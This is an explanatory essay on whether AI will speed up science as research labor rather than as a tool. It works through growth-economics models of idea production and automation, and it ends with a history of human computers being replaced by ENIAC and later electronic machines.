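# Is AI a Research Tool or Research Labor? Why Past Tools May Not Predict AI's Effect on Science

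## The argument that AI is a new kind of research input

In scientific research, people choose the questions, design the experiments and interpret the results, using equipment such as microscopes, computers and software. Companies build and sell artificial intelligence (AI) much like other equipment, but AI systems now do some of the thinking that researchers used to do themselves. Economists and AI forecasters disagree about what this means for the speed of science. If AI is one more research tool, the history of earlier tools is a fair guide to its effect and suggests that the effect will be modest. But that history may be a poor guide if AI in effect adds to the number of researchers, because no earlier tool did that on a large scale.

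### Steady growth through 150 years of new tools

Average income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, which multiplies it nearly twentyfold. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, cites this record near the start of his essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Conversable Economist (2026), the blog of Timothy Taylor, managing editor of the journal that published the essay, reproduces Jones's list of inventions from that period: electrification, the internal combustion engine, airplanes, antibiotics, transistors, personal computers, and the internet. Many of these also automated part of the work of finding new ideas, for example through better scientific instruments, yet, puzzlingly, none of them appears to have changed the long-run growth rate.

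Computing is the most extreme case. By Jones's comparison, a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Income growing at 2% a year only about triples over the same period. Jones attributes the gap to the work people still have to do. A computer can invert a matrix (a routine step in many calculations) at enormous speed, but a person has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

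Income is an indirect measure of science, and a steady growth rate has more than one explanation. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2025) pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to spread through the economy, so faster research would show up late in the income figures. He also suggested that ideas are getting harder to find, and that each great invention may have kept growth from slowing down. If so, the tools helped research about enough to offset the rising difficulty. The income figures therefore don't show how fast the economy would have grown without computers, but they do show that no tool so far has produced a visible and lasting acceleration.

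In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2012) made a similar case about science. He observed that computers had become about a million times faster since 1960 and that the number of scientists had grown exponentially, yet physics advanced no faster between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before. He built a toy model in which the first researchers in a field make the easy, important discoveries and leave less for those who follow. In the model, each discovery speeds up a self-improving AI's work, but later discoveries matter less and less, so its progress fades unless someone supplies exponentially more computing power. Chollet acknowledged that he had no data for the model's main assumption, and his view of progress in physics was also an impression.

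### The sceptic's inference

Past tools, including tools that automated parts of research, did not visibly accelerate science. The sceptic argues that AI is another such tool, so it will probably not accelerate science soon either.

People can hold versions of this view without thinking that AI is weak. Taylor accepts that AI capabilities have grown very rapidly and will continue to, but still expects the effect on total economic growth to be modest "for a decade or two". Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, defended the tool view in a July 2026 keynote, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). His main example is programming, where successive waves of tools since the days of machine code have each raised productivity nearly tenfold, while employment in software engineering grew by a factor of roughly 10,000 because there was so much more code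 to write. Narayanan compares the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who stays in control while the machine does the heavy lifting. He says the claim holds unless some break with the past occurs, such as AI systems that build their own successors, and he doubts that even this would change the economy suddenly.

Jones reads his own graph more optimistically than the sceptic does. In the San Francisco talk, he called continued 2% growth the worst case and said he leaned towards the view that AI could change things profoundly over 25 years. His February 2026 slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* present both acceleration and "business as usual" as possibilities, and summarise his simulations as "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!"

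The inference matters because some forecasters define transformative AI by its effect on growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, used one such definition from his colleague Ajeya Cotra. Under this definition, AI is transformative if it drives growth of gross world product, the combined output of all countries, to about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate. Strong reasons to expect 3% growth until 2100 would therefore also be strong reasons to expect no transformative AI this century. Davidson wrote the report partly to find out whether economics provided such reasons, and concluded that it did not.

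More recent forecasts focus on AI research. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) extends current trends in computing power and algorithms. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032, and most of its simulations show research output 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. A sceptic could accept the automation forecast but doubt the predicted output, since computers took over a great deal of calculation without multiplying discoveries at anything like that rate. Forecast dates also depend on modeling choices. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), changes to the group's forecasting model, mainly in how it treats automated AI research, shifted the median date for full automation of coding by roughly three to five years. New data about AI had changed the group's views less.

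### Capital, labor and substitution

The reply to the sceptic draws on economics, where labor is the work people do and capital is the produced equipment they do it with. When a restaurant washes its dishes, the person at the sink supplies labor, and the brushes and dishwashing machine are capital.

The brushes and the washer are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. A washer with a brush cleans far more plates than one without. But fifty extra brushes don't help a single washer, who has only two hands. The dishwashing machine is largely a substitute for the washer because it does the same job. Each additional machine cleans more plates without another person at the sink, although somebody still has to load it.

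Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If machine time becomes 1% cheaper compared with wages, and the restaurant responds by using 2% more machine time per hour of labor, σ is 2. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output, as the washer's hours do however many brushes the owner buys. When σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. As Davidson points out, this is a weaker condition than perfect substitution. Some amount of capital must be able to replace one worker, but that amount may be very large.

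Research has the same two inputs, capital and labor. Research capital is produced equipment such as telescopes, computers and software. Research labor is the work of thinking, deciding and carrying out research steps, whoever or whatever does it. By these definitions, an AI system can be capital in a company's accounts and also supply research labor. Davidson worked through both descriptions. In the first, AI systems that can do any human task join the workforce, so total labor equals human labor plus AI labor. In the second, they remain capital but substitute for workers much better than earlier capital did. Both lead to the same prediction in his models, which suggests that the label matters less than how much of the researcher's work AI can take over.

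### The reply in four premises

The reply accepts the growth record and denies that AI belongs with the earlier tools. It has four premises:

1. Earlier research tools were capital. They made researchers more productive, but they needed researchers to use them.
2. The supply of researchers was limited. A rich society could buy more instruments quickly, but it could not quickly produce more scientists.
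3. AI can do researchers' work, and so can take their place as well as assist them.
4. AI can be copied. Once one system can do the work, anyone with more computing power can run more of it.

If all four hold, the amount of research labor no longer depends on the number of people and can grow with investment in computing. That was never true while electricity, transistors and the internet were spreading, so the record from those periods does not settle what will happen with AI.

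Davidson illustrated the first premise with laptops. If we kept making good laptops and handing them out around the world, output would rise at first, because people work better with them, and then stop rising once nobody was left to use the next one. He also considered the objection that machines have replaced research labor before, since scientists no longer calculate by hand, and growth did not speed up. He conceded that if AI merely continues automation at its past pace, there is no particular reason to expect explosive growth. The tasks that people still do would continue to limit growth, and only something close to full automation would remove that limit. The first premise therefore has to mean that earlier tools took over some research tasks and left the rest to people. It would be too strong if it meant that no earlier tool did a researcher's job.

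For the second premise, Davidson looked further back than Jones's 150 years. Over most of history, he argued, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output again. Population was "accumulable", his term for an input that grows when output grows. This loop broke in rich countries around 1880, when families began to have fewer children as they became richer, and growth settled at a steady rate. AI that could replace workers would restore the loop, with more output producing more machines instead of more people. Asked whether he was claiming that "this time is different", Davidson answered yes and no. The returns to AI research would far exceed the returns to past research, he said, but an expanding workforce that speeds up growth would repeat an older pattern. He called explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain.

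Holden Karnofsky, who had prompted Davidson's investigation, isolated the fourth premise in a thought experiment the same year. In *The Duplicator*, he imagined a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that makes instant copies of people, with each copy costing something to make. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing method CRISPR, could pursue all the experiments she has no time for. His worked example begins with 100 people who produce 100 units of output and have five ideas a year, enough to raise productivity by 5%. Every ten units of output buy one more copy. Growth is slow at first but accelerates until the numbers are too large for the spreadsheet. If the population instead grows at a constant rate, the spreadsheet can handle about a thousand years of growth. Karnofsky added that more people bring faster progress only if their number grows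 faster than ideas become harder to find.

The most recent version of this reply, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), concerns only AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include Davidson and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, concede that technology already has feedback loops: better chips run better software for designing chips. They write that AI may differ in "how much AI systems would contribute to producing the next generation". As AI takes over more research tasks from people, each advance would speed up a growing share of the work. They also estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at about today's running costs, a single leading developer's computing power could support copies equivalent to at least millions of top researchers, where such companies now employ thousands. On this account, AI differs from chip-design software in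 degree, which is a more careful claim than that AI is labor and everything before it was a tool, and is easier to check.

### Which premises evidence can test

Historians can examine the first premise case by case, by asking what happened to the people whose research tasks a machine took over. The head counts behind the second premise are not in doubt. Chan and colleagues estimate that the US researcher population took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. That is fast for a profession, but they think a fully automated research workforce could grow as much in months or years. It is harder to establish whether the limited supply of people explains the steady growth rate, because the answer depends on a model of growth. Davidson put the probability that population growth ultimately explains the steady rate at about 75%, and allowed that the difficulty of making discoveries may instead have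 risen faster in the twentieth century.

The third premise can be tested most directly, because researchers can give AI systems real research problems and judge the results. In his keynote, Narayanan described a project in which his team gives AI agents a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem that human researchers have solved. The solution is unpublished, so the agents cannot look it up, and people who have spent months on the problem assess the agents' work. Such experiments can show how much of a researcher's work AI does now, but not that it will one day do nearly all of it, as Davidson's version of the reply requires.

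Software can be copied, so the open questions for the fourth premise are how much each copy costs to run and how much it adds. A million copies of one system may repeat each other's work, or wait for results that only one of them can produce. Chan and colleagues list both problems. They say that estimating the returns to additional research effort requires figures on how AI companies divide research spending among staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers, and that the companies hold most of these figures themselves.

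National growth statistics will probably be the last evidence to arrive, and even a clear rise in productivity would need careful interpretation. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) use the light bulb to explain why. Electric light raised productivity growth while it spread and left output per hour permanently higher, but the growth rate fell back once everyone had it. Baily and colleagues call generative AI's effect on the process of innovation a crucial open question.

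The four premises imply that research labor could grow very fast, but they also don't show that this would speed up economic growth. Research labor has already increased greatly, as have tools. The number of researchers rose exponentially over the past 80 years, while income per person in the leading economies kept growing at the same steady rate.

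## Why better tools and more researchers affect growth differently

Research has grown fast while incomes have grown at a steady rate. Growth economists' standard explanation is that each advance makes the next one harder, so it takes ever more researchers to keep technology improving at the same pace. This explanation is based on the idea production function, a formula that gives the rate of new discoveries from research inputs and the stock of existing ideas. Economists can use it to work out how growth would respond to better tools, more researchers, or machines taking over the researchers' work.

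### The idea production function

A common version is

dA/dt = B · S^λ · A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas, which economists measure by the level of technology, and dA/dt is the amount research adds to it each year. S is the number of researchers, and B is the quality of their tools.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the number of new ideas rises when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many new ideas. In practice, some researchers duplicate each other's work, so λ is probably lower. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers produces 68% more new ideas.

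The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if earlier discoveries mostly help, as calculus helped physics, and negative if researchers make the easy discoveries first and the remaining ones take more work.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth of A = B · S^λ ÷ A^(1−φ)

This rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. As long as the tools don't change, the top grows λ times as fast as the number of researchers, and the bottom grows (1 − φ) times as fast as technology. Setting the two equal gives

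steady growth of A = λ × growth of S ÷ (1 − φ)

When φ is below 1, the economy gradually moves towards this rate. If technology grows faster for a while, ideas become harder to find faster than the research workforce grows, and progress slows again.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known estimates of research productivity. In many industries, products and firms, research effort was rising substantially while its productivity fell sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips, for instance, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

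*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses that group's figures for the whole economy. Research effort grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015, and with λ at 0.75 the estimate of 1 − φ is 2.4, so φ is −1.4. Steady growth is then 0.75 × 4.3% ÷ 2.4, or about 1.3% a year. (The paper rounds the growth of research effort to 4% and gets 1.25%.) Under these values, every 1% rise in technology requires 3.2% more researchers to keep growth from slowing.

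### One improvement and continuing growth

Suppose all researchers' tools suddenly become ten times as good, so that B rises tenfold. At first, discoveries arrive ten times as fast, and technology grows by 13% a year instead of 1.3%. But researchers also reach the harder problems sooner, so growth slows. With the values above, it is below 4% after ten years and about 1.6% after fifty, and it keeps falling towards its old rate. Technology ends up 2.6 times as high as it would have been, since 10^(1/2.4) is 2.6. This is a large lead, equal to about 70 years of ordinary progress, but it stops growing.

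MacAskill and Moorhouse think that most new technologies work like this, and give the photocopier as an example. The Xerox 914, released in 1959, saved researchers trips to the library. It also saved time for the Xerox engineers designing the next photocopier, so the photocopier technically contributed to its own improvement, but this feedback died out almost at once.

If the tools instead stay the same and research effort grows by 20% a year, growth in technology rises towards 0.75 × 20% ÷ 2.4, or a little over 6% a year. It stays there for as long as research effort keeps growing at that pace.

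It is tempting to conclude that tools raise the level of technology and researchers raise its growth rate. But the two examples differ in another way, because the tools improve once and the researchers keep multiplying. A single tenfold increase in the number of researchers would also have only a level effect, and a smaller one, roughly a doubling. Conversely, tools that improve every year raise the steady growth rate. The full formula is

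steady growth of A = (λ × growth of S + growth of B) ÷ (1 − φ)

so tools that get 2.4% better each year would add a full percentage point to growth. The formula treats tools and researchers much alike, and any lasting difference between them has to come from somewhere else.

### Why the supply of researchers mattered

The pool of researchers grew by 4.3% a year, doubling about every 16 years, so it is wrong to reply to the sceptic, as some people do, that earlier tools served a fixed pool. In the model, technology kept growing only because the pool did. Rich societies expanded the pool partly by moving a larger share of their people into research, but that share has a limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that population growth, now around 1% a year and declining, eventually caps the growth of the research workforce. If the workforce grew by 1% a year, the formula would give technological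 growth of only 0.3% a year.

According to Davidson, the feedback loop in which more output leads to more people has been broken since about 1880. The careful version of the second premise is therefore that the number of researchers grew, but economic growth did little to speed up that growth.

### Why better computers added so little

The formula allows tools to raise growth, so the claim that they cannot needs correcting too. Computers have improved by roughly 40% a year since the early 1970s. If research tools as a whole had improved that fast, annual technology growth would have been well over ten percentage points higher. So B, the quality of tools in the formula, must have risen far more slowly than computing power.

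The usual explanation is that computers and researchers are complements. When research combines several inputs, the combined input grows at the average of their growth rates, weighted by each input's share of research spending. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between computing and research labor is below 1, an input that becomes abundant and cheap takes up a shrinking share of spending, so its growth counts for less in the average. Suppose σ is 0.75 and computers start with 20% of research spending. Even if their power rose without limit, the combined research input would never quite double, and technology would end up about 23% higher. If σ were 1, computers' share would stay at 20%, and better computers would raise growth for as long as they kept improving.

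*Are Ideas Really Getting Harder To Find?* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2022) adds research capital to the idea production function and fits it to US data from 1968 to 2019. The estimated σ between research capital and research labor is 0.7 to 0.8, clearly below 1. This supports the reply's first premise, that past equipment, on average, needed researchers to go with it.

The same paper gives less support to the second premise. Growiec and colleagues argue that equipment was the scarcer input and held research back. Research capital grew by 3.4% a year between 1968 and 2014 and research labor by 2.1%, but each researcher also became about 1% more productive every year, so the effective supply of labor almost kept up. On their reading, finding ideas takes more sophisticated laboratories, rather than ideas simply being harder to find. If so, a shortage of equipment would soon limit what a large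 increase in research labor could achieve.

The findings depend heavily on how discovery is measured. Growiec and colleagues count patent applications, which rose by 1.1% a year per researcher. Bloom and colleagues use economy-wide productivity growth, which did not rise even though research effort did. A patent application may cover a minor variation or a major invention, and productivity figures reflect many things besides research. The estimate of σ is also an average over all research equipment, from telescopes to computers, during a period when no equipment could do most of a researcher's thinking, so it is not conclusive evidence of what σ will be for AI.

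### Putting machines in the place of researchers

If machines could do everything researchers do, more output would again lead to more research, and S in the formula would be the number of machines.

In *What if we could automate invention?*, the economist Matt Clancy uses a staircase to illustrate the consequences. Each step up is a tenfold increase in the energy a civilisation can use, and takes twice as many years of inventors' work as the step before. If the number of human inventors doubles every century, the economy climbs one step per century. If robots do the inventing instead, each step lets the economy build ten times as many robots, while the next step takes only twice as much work, so it is finished in a fifth of the time. The first step takes a century, the second twenty years, the third four years, and the fourth less than one. But if each step allowed fewer than twice as many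 robots, progress would slow, even with robots doing all the inventing.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a book chapter that Clancy's essay explains, derived the condition for acceleration formally. In their model people produce goods with the help of ideas, and the economy invests part of its output in machines. Once machines replace people in all research tasks, the idea production function becomes

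dA/dt = K · A^φ

where K is the stock of machines. More ideas raise output, and more output pays for more machines. If K simply rises in proportion to A, one can replace it with A, and the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^φ. When φ is positive, growth speeds up as technology advances.

For example, if φ is 0.5 and technology starts out growing at 2% a year, its growth rate reaches 4% after 50 years, 8% after 75 and 20% after 90. After 100 years, the formula gives infinite output. Aghion and colleagues prove that the full model, in which machines accumulate separately, also reaches infinity in finite time. No real economy could produce infinite output, so in practice the result means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

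The condition "φ above 0" assumes that λ is 1, meaning that adding machines does not make each one less productive. If λ is lower, φ has to exceed 1 − λ, which is 0.25 when λ is 0.75.

### When some tasks stay human

Aghion and colleagues also model partial automation. They divide research into many tasks, all of them needed, and assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1. People do the tasks that machines cannot, and those tasks limit total research output.

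Suppose machines take over half the tasks and their work soon becomes abundant. People now concentrate on the remaining half, so each of those tasks gets twice as much human work. If σ is 0.5, abundant machine work on the automated tasks doubles research output again, for the same total effect as four times as many researchers. Like the tenfold better tool, this is a one-time improvement, so long-run growth returns to its old rate. The table shows what Aghion and colleagues' formula gives for higher automation shares, using the values of λ and φ from MacAskill and Moorhouse.

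| Automation share | Equivalent increase in researchers | Eventual rise in technology | Years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times | 1.5 times | 32 |
| 90% | 100 times | 4.2 times | 107 |
| 99% | 10,000 times | 18 times | 214 |

If σ were close to zero, the years in the last column would halve. Either way, an economy that automated 99% of research would eventually gain a century or two of additional progress, much of it early on, before growth settled back to its old rate. The usual summary of this result, that growth does not explode while people still do some of the tasks, leaves out how large this one-time gain can be.

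Growth can also stay higher for as long as automation keeps advancing. In Clancy's example, machines take over 2.3% of the remaining research tasks every year. The people they free move to the tasks that are left, so human effort on each of those tasks grows by 3% a year, with 2.3% coming from automation and 0.7% from population growth. The economy then climbs a step every 23 years instead of every hundred. This pace depends on how fast automation advances, so it is the same whether machines do 1% of the tasks or 99%.

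Clancy thinks this fits the computer age, when researchers handed one task after another to machines while growth stayed steady or slowed. The model is consistent with that history, since continuing automation may have offset slower growth in the number of researchers or harder problems. But nobody has measured what fraction of research tasks computers took over each year, so the model can be compared with that history only loosely. In the model, past growth is also a poor guide to the final stage, because the machines' share of tasks can rise for a century without speeding up growth, which then accelerates sharply if machines become able to do the last of the tasks.

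All this depends on σ being below 1. Aghion and colleagues show that if σ equals 1 and machines do enough of the tasks, growth can explode before automation is complete. In the copy of the chapter on his website, Charles Jones notes in the margin that the last step of the printed proof is wrong. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, found the mistake and supplied a correct proof, and Jones links to another by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

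If σ is above 1, researchers are not essential, and accumulating equipment can cause explosive growth without any new automation. Aghion and colleagues give this as one reason to treat a σ below 1 as the natural case. Their argument is stronger for the past, when equipment accumulated for generations without causing explosive growth, than for AI, whose main novelty may be a higher σ.

### When ideas keep getting harder to find

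Full automation leads to explosive growth only if φ is positive, but Bloom and colleagues estimate that φ is well below zero, at −2.1 if λ is 1 and −1.4 if λ is 0.75. If φ is that low and the population is fixed, then even with machines doing all the research, problems would get harder faster than the number of machines increased, so growth would jump when the machines took over and then fade.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised September 2025) works out what happens if the population keeps growing. It takes the ratio of λ to 1 − φ to be about one third. Before automation, technology grows in the long run at a third of the rate of population growth. After machines take over research, and only research, it grows at half the rate of population growth. If the population grows 1% a year, technology growth rises from 0.33% to 0.5% a year. On these numbers,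 full automation of science would leave long-run growth lower than what rich countries are used to.

It is uncertain whether φ would be the same for machines as for people. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two reasons why research gets harder. One is that people have to learn more before reaching the frontier of a field, which may not be a problem for an AI system that can absorb much more of what is known. The other is that the best discoveries may already have been made. AI might be a better fisherman, they write, but it would "not change what is in the pond".

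Trammell and Korinek add that research drew in less able researchers as it expanded, so head counts overstate how much research ability was added. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), whom they cite, adjust for this and put the ratio at about three fifths. Copies of the best AI system would not become less able as their number grew. But three fifths is still below 1, the value at which automating research alone produces sustained growth.

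The ratio is well above 1 in some fields. Chip density grew about five times as fast as the number of researchers working on it, which puts the ratio for semiconductors near 5 if advances from other industries played no part. Bloom and colleagues use semiconductors as a prime example of ideas getting harder to find. Both findings can hold because improving chips takes more researchers than it used to, but chips improved much faster than the number of researchers rose. If better chips then make it possible to run more machine researchers, the feedback loop can speed up. Trammell and Korinek also report estimates above 1 for software, which matter most for AI research that improves AI.

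### When machines also make the goods

The argument so far assumes that machines replace people only in research and that production still needs human workers. If machines also do more of the work in factories and offices, research benefits further, because a new idea raises output and part of that output pays for more machines. These machines raise output again, and some of the machines added this way are used for research.

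Trammell and Korinek capture the strength of this loop with the exponent α, the percentage by which output rises when the stock of machines rises by 1%. In their model a 1% advance in technology eventually raises the number of machines by 1/(1 − α) percent. Today α is about one third, so the increase is 1.5%. With research fully automated, growth explodes if

λ ÷ (1 − α) is greater than 1 − φ

If the ratio of λ to 1 − φ is one third, α has to exceed two thirds, twice its present value. Under the more favorable estimate of three fifths, an α of 0.4 is enough. If machines can do all the work in production, α is 1 and the condition holds no matter how negative φ is, because machines then build more machines without running short of workers.

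Trammell and Korinek therefore think automated production is the more reliable route to fast growth. Automated research would add to that growth, but might not be enough by itself. Machine researchers could also help develop the robots that automated production still lacks. Land and other natural resources would remain scarce, but their share of income is below 5%, and Trammell and Korinek expect this scarcity to slow growth only after a long period of acceleration.

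Limits on particular technologies can also slow economic growth. Aghion and colleagues compare computing speed, which has risen about a hundred-billionfold since the Second World War, with the efficiency of power plants, which has improved modestly and is limited by physics. If output needs both technologies, progress in the slower one eventually determines growth, even if machines do all the work.

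### A fast decade without an explosion

Whether growth explodes is a question about the very long run. Over the next few decades, how far research effort can rise may matter more, and a large temporary increase in growth does not require φ to have any particular value.

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how much research effort it would take to fit a century of technological progress into ten years. With λ at 0.75, making technology grow ten times as fast as usual requires about 21.5 times as much effort at the start. Effort then has to grow by 40% a year, ten times the usual 4%, to keep up with the increasing difficulty of discovery. That growth multiplies effort by another 29 over the decade. The total increase is about 600-fold, equivalent to nearly doubling research effort every year.

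No human workforce could grow like that, but computing power might. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if the software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. The world has about that many human researchers. The stock of these chips had been doubling every ten months, and at that pace a 600-fold increase would take less than eight years. In a scenario that MacAskill and Moorhouse call conservative, AI research effort grows ten-millionfold in the decade after it matches human research effort, and technology advances as much as it would in more than 300 years at the ordinary pace. They accept that physical experiments and equipment would keep progress below this figure, but they think it would still amount to at least a century's worth in the decade.

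A 600-fold increase is far beyond anything in the data behind the formula, and a different formula that fits today's conditions equally well can give a very different result. MacAskill and Moorhouse test one that Trammell suggested, in which each doubling of research effort adds the same fixed amount to the growth rate. A ten-millionfold increase in effort then raises growth from 1.5% a year to just under 20%. That is still more than the tenfold acceleration they are looking for, but this version doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that when it does, the case for a tenfold acceleration is no longer clear.

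In other models, growth is limited less by the number of researchers than by companies' incentive to invest in innovation. Companies invest in an innovation because they can profit from it until a rival improves on it. If AI makes the next innovation arrive sooner, those profits end sooner and the incentive weakens. Aghion and colleagues give an example in which automating one stage of innovation lowers growth by discouraging people from doing the stage that still requires human work.

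Trammell and Korinek also discuss a hard ceiling on the speed of research, which could exist because, for example, some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Past data cannot easily rule this out, because past growth can be used to estimate only the ratio of λ to 1 − φ. That ratio could be the same whether extra researchers help a lot while ideas get much harder to find, or extra researchers help very little while ideas get only slightly harder to find. In the second case, millions of machine researchers would add far less in their first decade than MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate, unless machines can divide up and coordinate research much better than people do.

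## When electronic computers replaced human computers

In one model by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over some research tasks completely while people do the rest. Something close to this happened to calculation. For almost two centuries, scientists who needed long calculations hired people with the job title "computer" to do them. After the Second World War, electronic machines replaced the whole occupation within about twenty years. This makes it a good test of the claim that earlier research tools only assisted people.

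### How human computers worked

Astronomers were the first to need teams for arithmetic. From 1767, human computers calculated the tables in Britain's *Nautical Almanac*, which sailors used for navigation. According to Times Higher Education's *Any ciphers with your supper, sir?*, the Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, devised the written instructions they followed, which had blanks for the answers. The New Atlantis describes how the Royal Observatory at Greenwich and the Bureau du Cadastre in Paris organized their calculations like factory work.

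In the large computing offices, a planning team broke a problem into small steps, and other people carried them out. Most of these workers were high-school graduates, not mathematicians, according to a Mathematical Association of America review of David Alan Grier's *When Computers Were Human* (Princeton University Press), the standard history. Their arithmetic was still research labor, because the research could not continue without it. Some human computers also contributed ideas. The Christian Science Monitor's article on the book gives the example of Mary Clem, who had only a high-school education and invented a system of "zero checks" for catching errors at Iowa State's statistical laboratory.

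The largest group was the Mathematical Tables Project, which a Depression-era relief agency, the Works Progress Administration, set up in New York in 1938. It had a staff of 450 by 1940, according to NIST, the US standards agency, and was then the largest computing organization in the world. The Christian Science Monitor puts the number of human computers at just over 300, half of them working with pencil and paper. According to an interview in Washington Technology's *Survival Guide* (2005), most of the recruits did not understand division and some had trouble with negative numbers, so the project formed separate groups for addition, subtraction and multiplication, and a very small one for long division. The people in charge had advanced degrees but could not find jobs as mathematicians because they were women, Jewish, black or disabled. One of them, Gertrude Blanch, had a doctorate in mathematics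 and met the project's head in a night class in physics.

This division of labor was extreme even for the time. Earlier computing offices mostly employed well-educated assistants who could work independently (Grier, 1998, *The Math Tables Project of the work projects administration*). Later machines could do the work of both kinds of office.

*When Computers Were Women* (Light, 1999) describes the roughly 200 women whom the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory recruited during World War II to calculate firing tables, which gunners used to aim. Most were college graduates, but the Army gave them a "subprofessional" grade. One of them, Kathleen McNulty, recalled that she had to calculate a shell's position for every tenth of a second it was in flight. Each step took about fifteen multiplications and a square root, and every few lines she checked the results with a separate formula. A 30-second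 flight therefore took 300 steps, or about 4,500 multiplications.

At Los Alamos, where scientists were designing the atomic bomb, the human computers included mathematics graduates, women with little technical training, and several of the scientists' wives. According to NIST, the Mathematical Tables Project also did calculations for the bomb, although its staff did not know what the calculations were for.

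Women also did the calculations for aircraft engineers at the Langley laboratory in Virginia, which belonged to the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the forerunner of NASA. Light quotes a 1942 memorandum in which the committee justified employing them on the grounds that freeing the engineers from calculation was worth more than the women's salaries. The engineers admitted that the women calculated faster and more accurately than they did. Human computers were substitutes for engineers in arithmetic and complements to them in everything else. Electronic computers later played both roles at a far lower price.

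### From forty hours to twenty seconds

The army wanted firing tables faster than people could produce them. Even with 200 computers, a single table took about a month, according to the National Women's History Museum's *Women and Computing*. Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania therefore built ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, to calculate the same tables. These are typical times for one trajectory:

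| Method | Time for one trajectory | Speed relative to hand |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, with a desk calculator | 40 hours | 1 |
| Differential analyzer | about 20 minutes | 120 |
| ENIAC | about 20 seconds | 7,200 |

The first figure comes from the American Physical Society's *December 1945*, an article on ENIAC's first program. At the human computers' salary of about $1,620 a year, forty hours of work cost the army roughly $30. Light gives a range from twenty minutes to several days, depending on the method. The lower end fits the differential analyzer, a large mechanical device that solved equations of motion. The time for ENIAC comes from Kathy Kleiman's account of its 1946 public demonstration, in a book excerpt on Engadget.

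The differential analyzer was already over a hundred times as fast as a person, but the army went on hiring people throughout the war because it needed more tables than the few existing analyzers could produce. Human computers kept their jobs until employers could buy enough fast machines to meet the demand.

The twenty seconds also leave out human work. The *New York Times* reported in 1946 that ENIAC had solved in 15 seconds a problem that would take a trained man several weeks. As Light points out, the newspaper ignored the time women had spent setting up the problem with switches and cables. ENIAC's first real task, testing a hydrogen bomb design, took a million punched cards. The machine's memory was so small that the operators had to print out intermediate results, punch them onto new cards and feed them back in. They had an answer within a month, and it revealed several flaws in the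 design.

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, measures the whole change on one scale. His unit is a million computations at the speed of a person who multiplies two five-digit numbers in 80 seconds, which would take 278 hours by hand. The table gives his median cost per unit for each period, in 2006 dollars.

| Period | Cost of 278 hours' worth of hand calculation |
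|---|---|
| By hand | $458 |
| 1900–1939 | $92 |
| 1940s | $26 |
| 1960s | 3 cents |
| 1980s | 0.005 cents |
| 2000–2006 | about a hundred-millionth of a cent |

Before the war, machines mainly helped people calculate. In a 1909 test by the manufacturer Burroughs, a clerk with an adding machine did in a minute and a half what took nine minutes by hand. In Tokyo in 1946, an abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in four of five contests. Nordhaus dates the break in the trend of computing costs to about 1944. The cost had fallen about 18-fold between hand calculation and the machines of the 1940s, and it fell nearly 200-billion-fold over the next six decades. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) finds that it has kept falling rapidly since, though more slowly from the mid-2010s.

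Nordhaus left out the cost of software, so his series tracks the cost of calculation rather than the full cost of getting a useful answer from a computer. People still had to write the programs, and their work did not become billions of times cheaper.

### What became of the people

By the 1960s, machines did nearly all scientific calculation. The large computing offices closed within two decades of World War II. The Mathematical Association of America describes this as the disappearance of a whole segment of the scientific community.

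Some human computers moved to the new machines. Herman Goldstine, the army officer who oversaw the ENIAC project, chose six of the best women, about 3% of the army's human computers, to program it. The engineers expected programming to be clerical work. They gave the women wiring diagrams and told them to figure out how the machine worked and then how to program it. The women learned to trace faults almost to the individual vacuum tube, and one of them, Betty Jean Jennings, thought they did this at least as well as the engineers.

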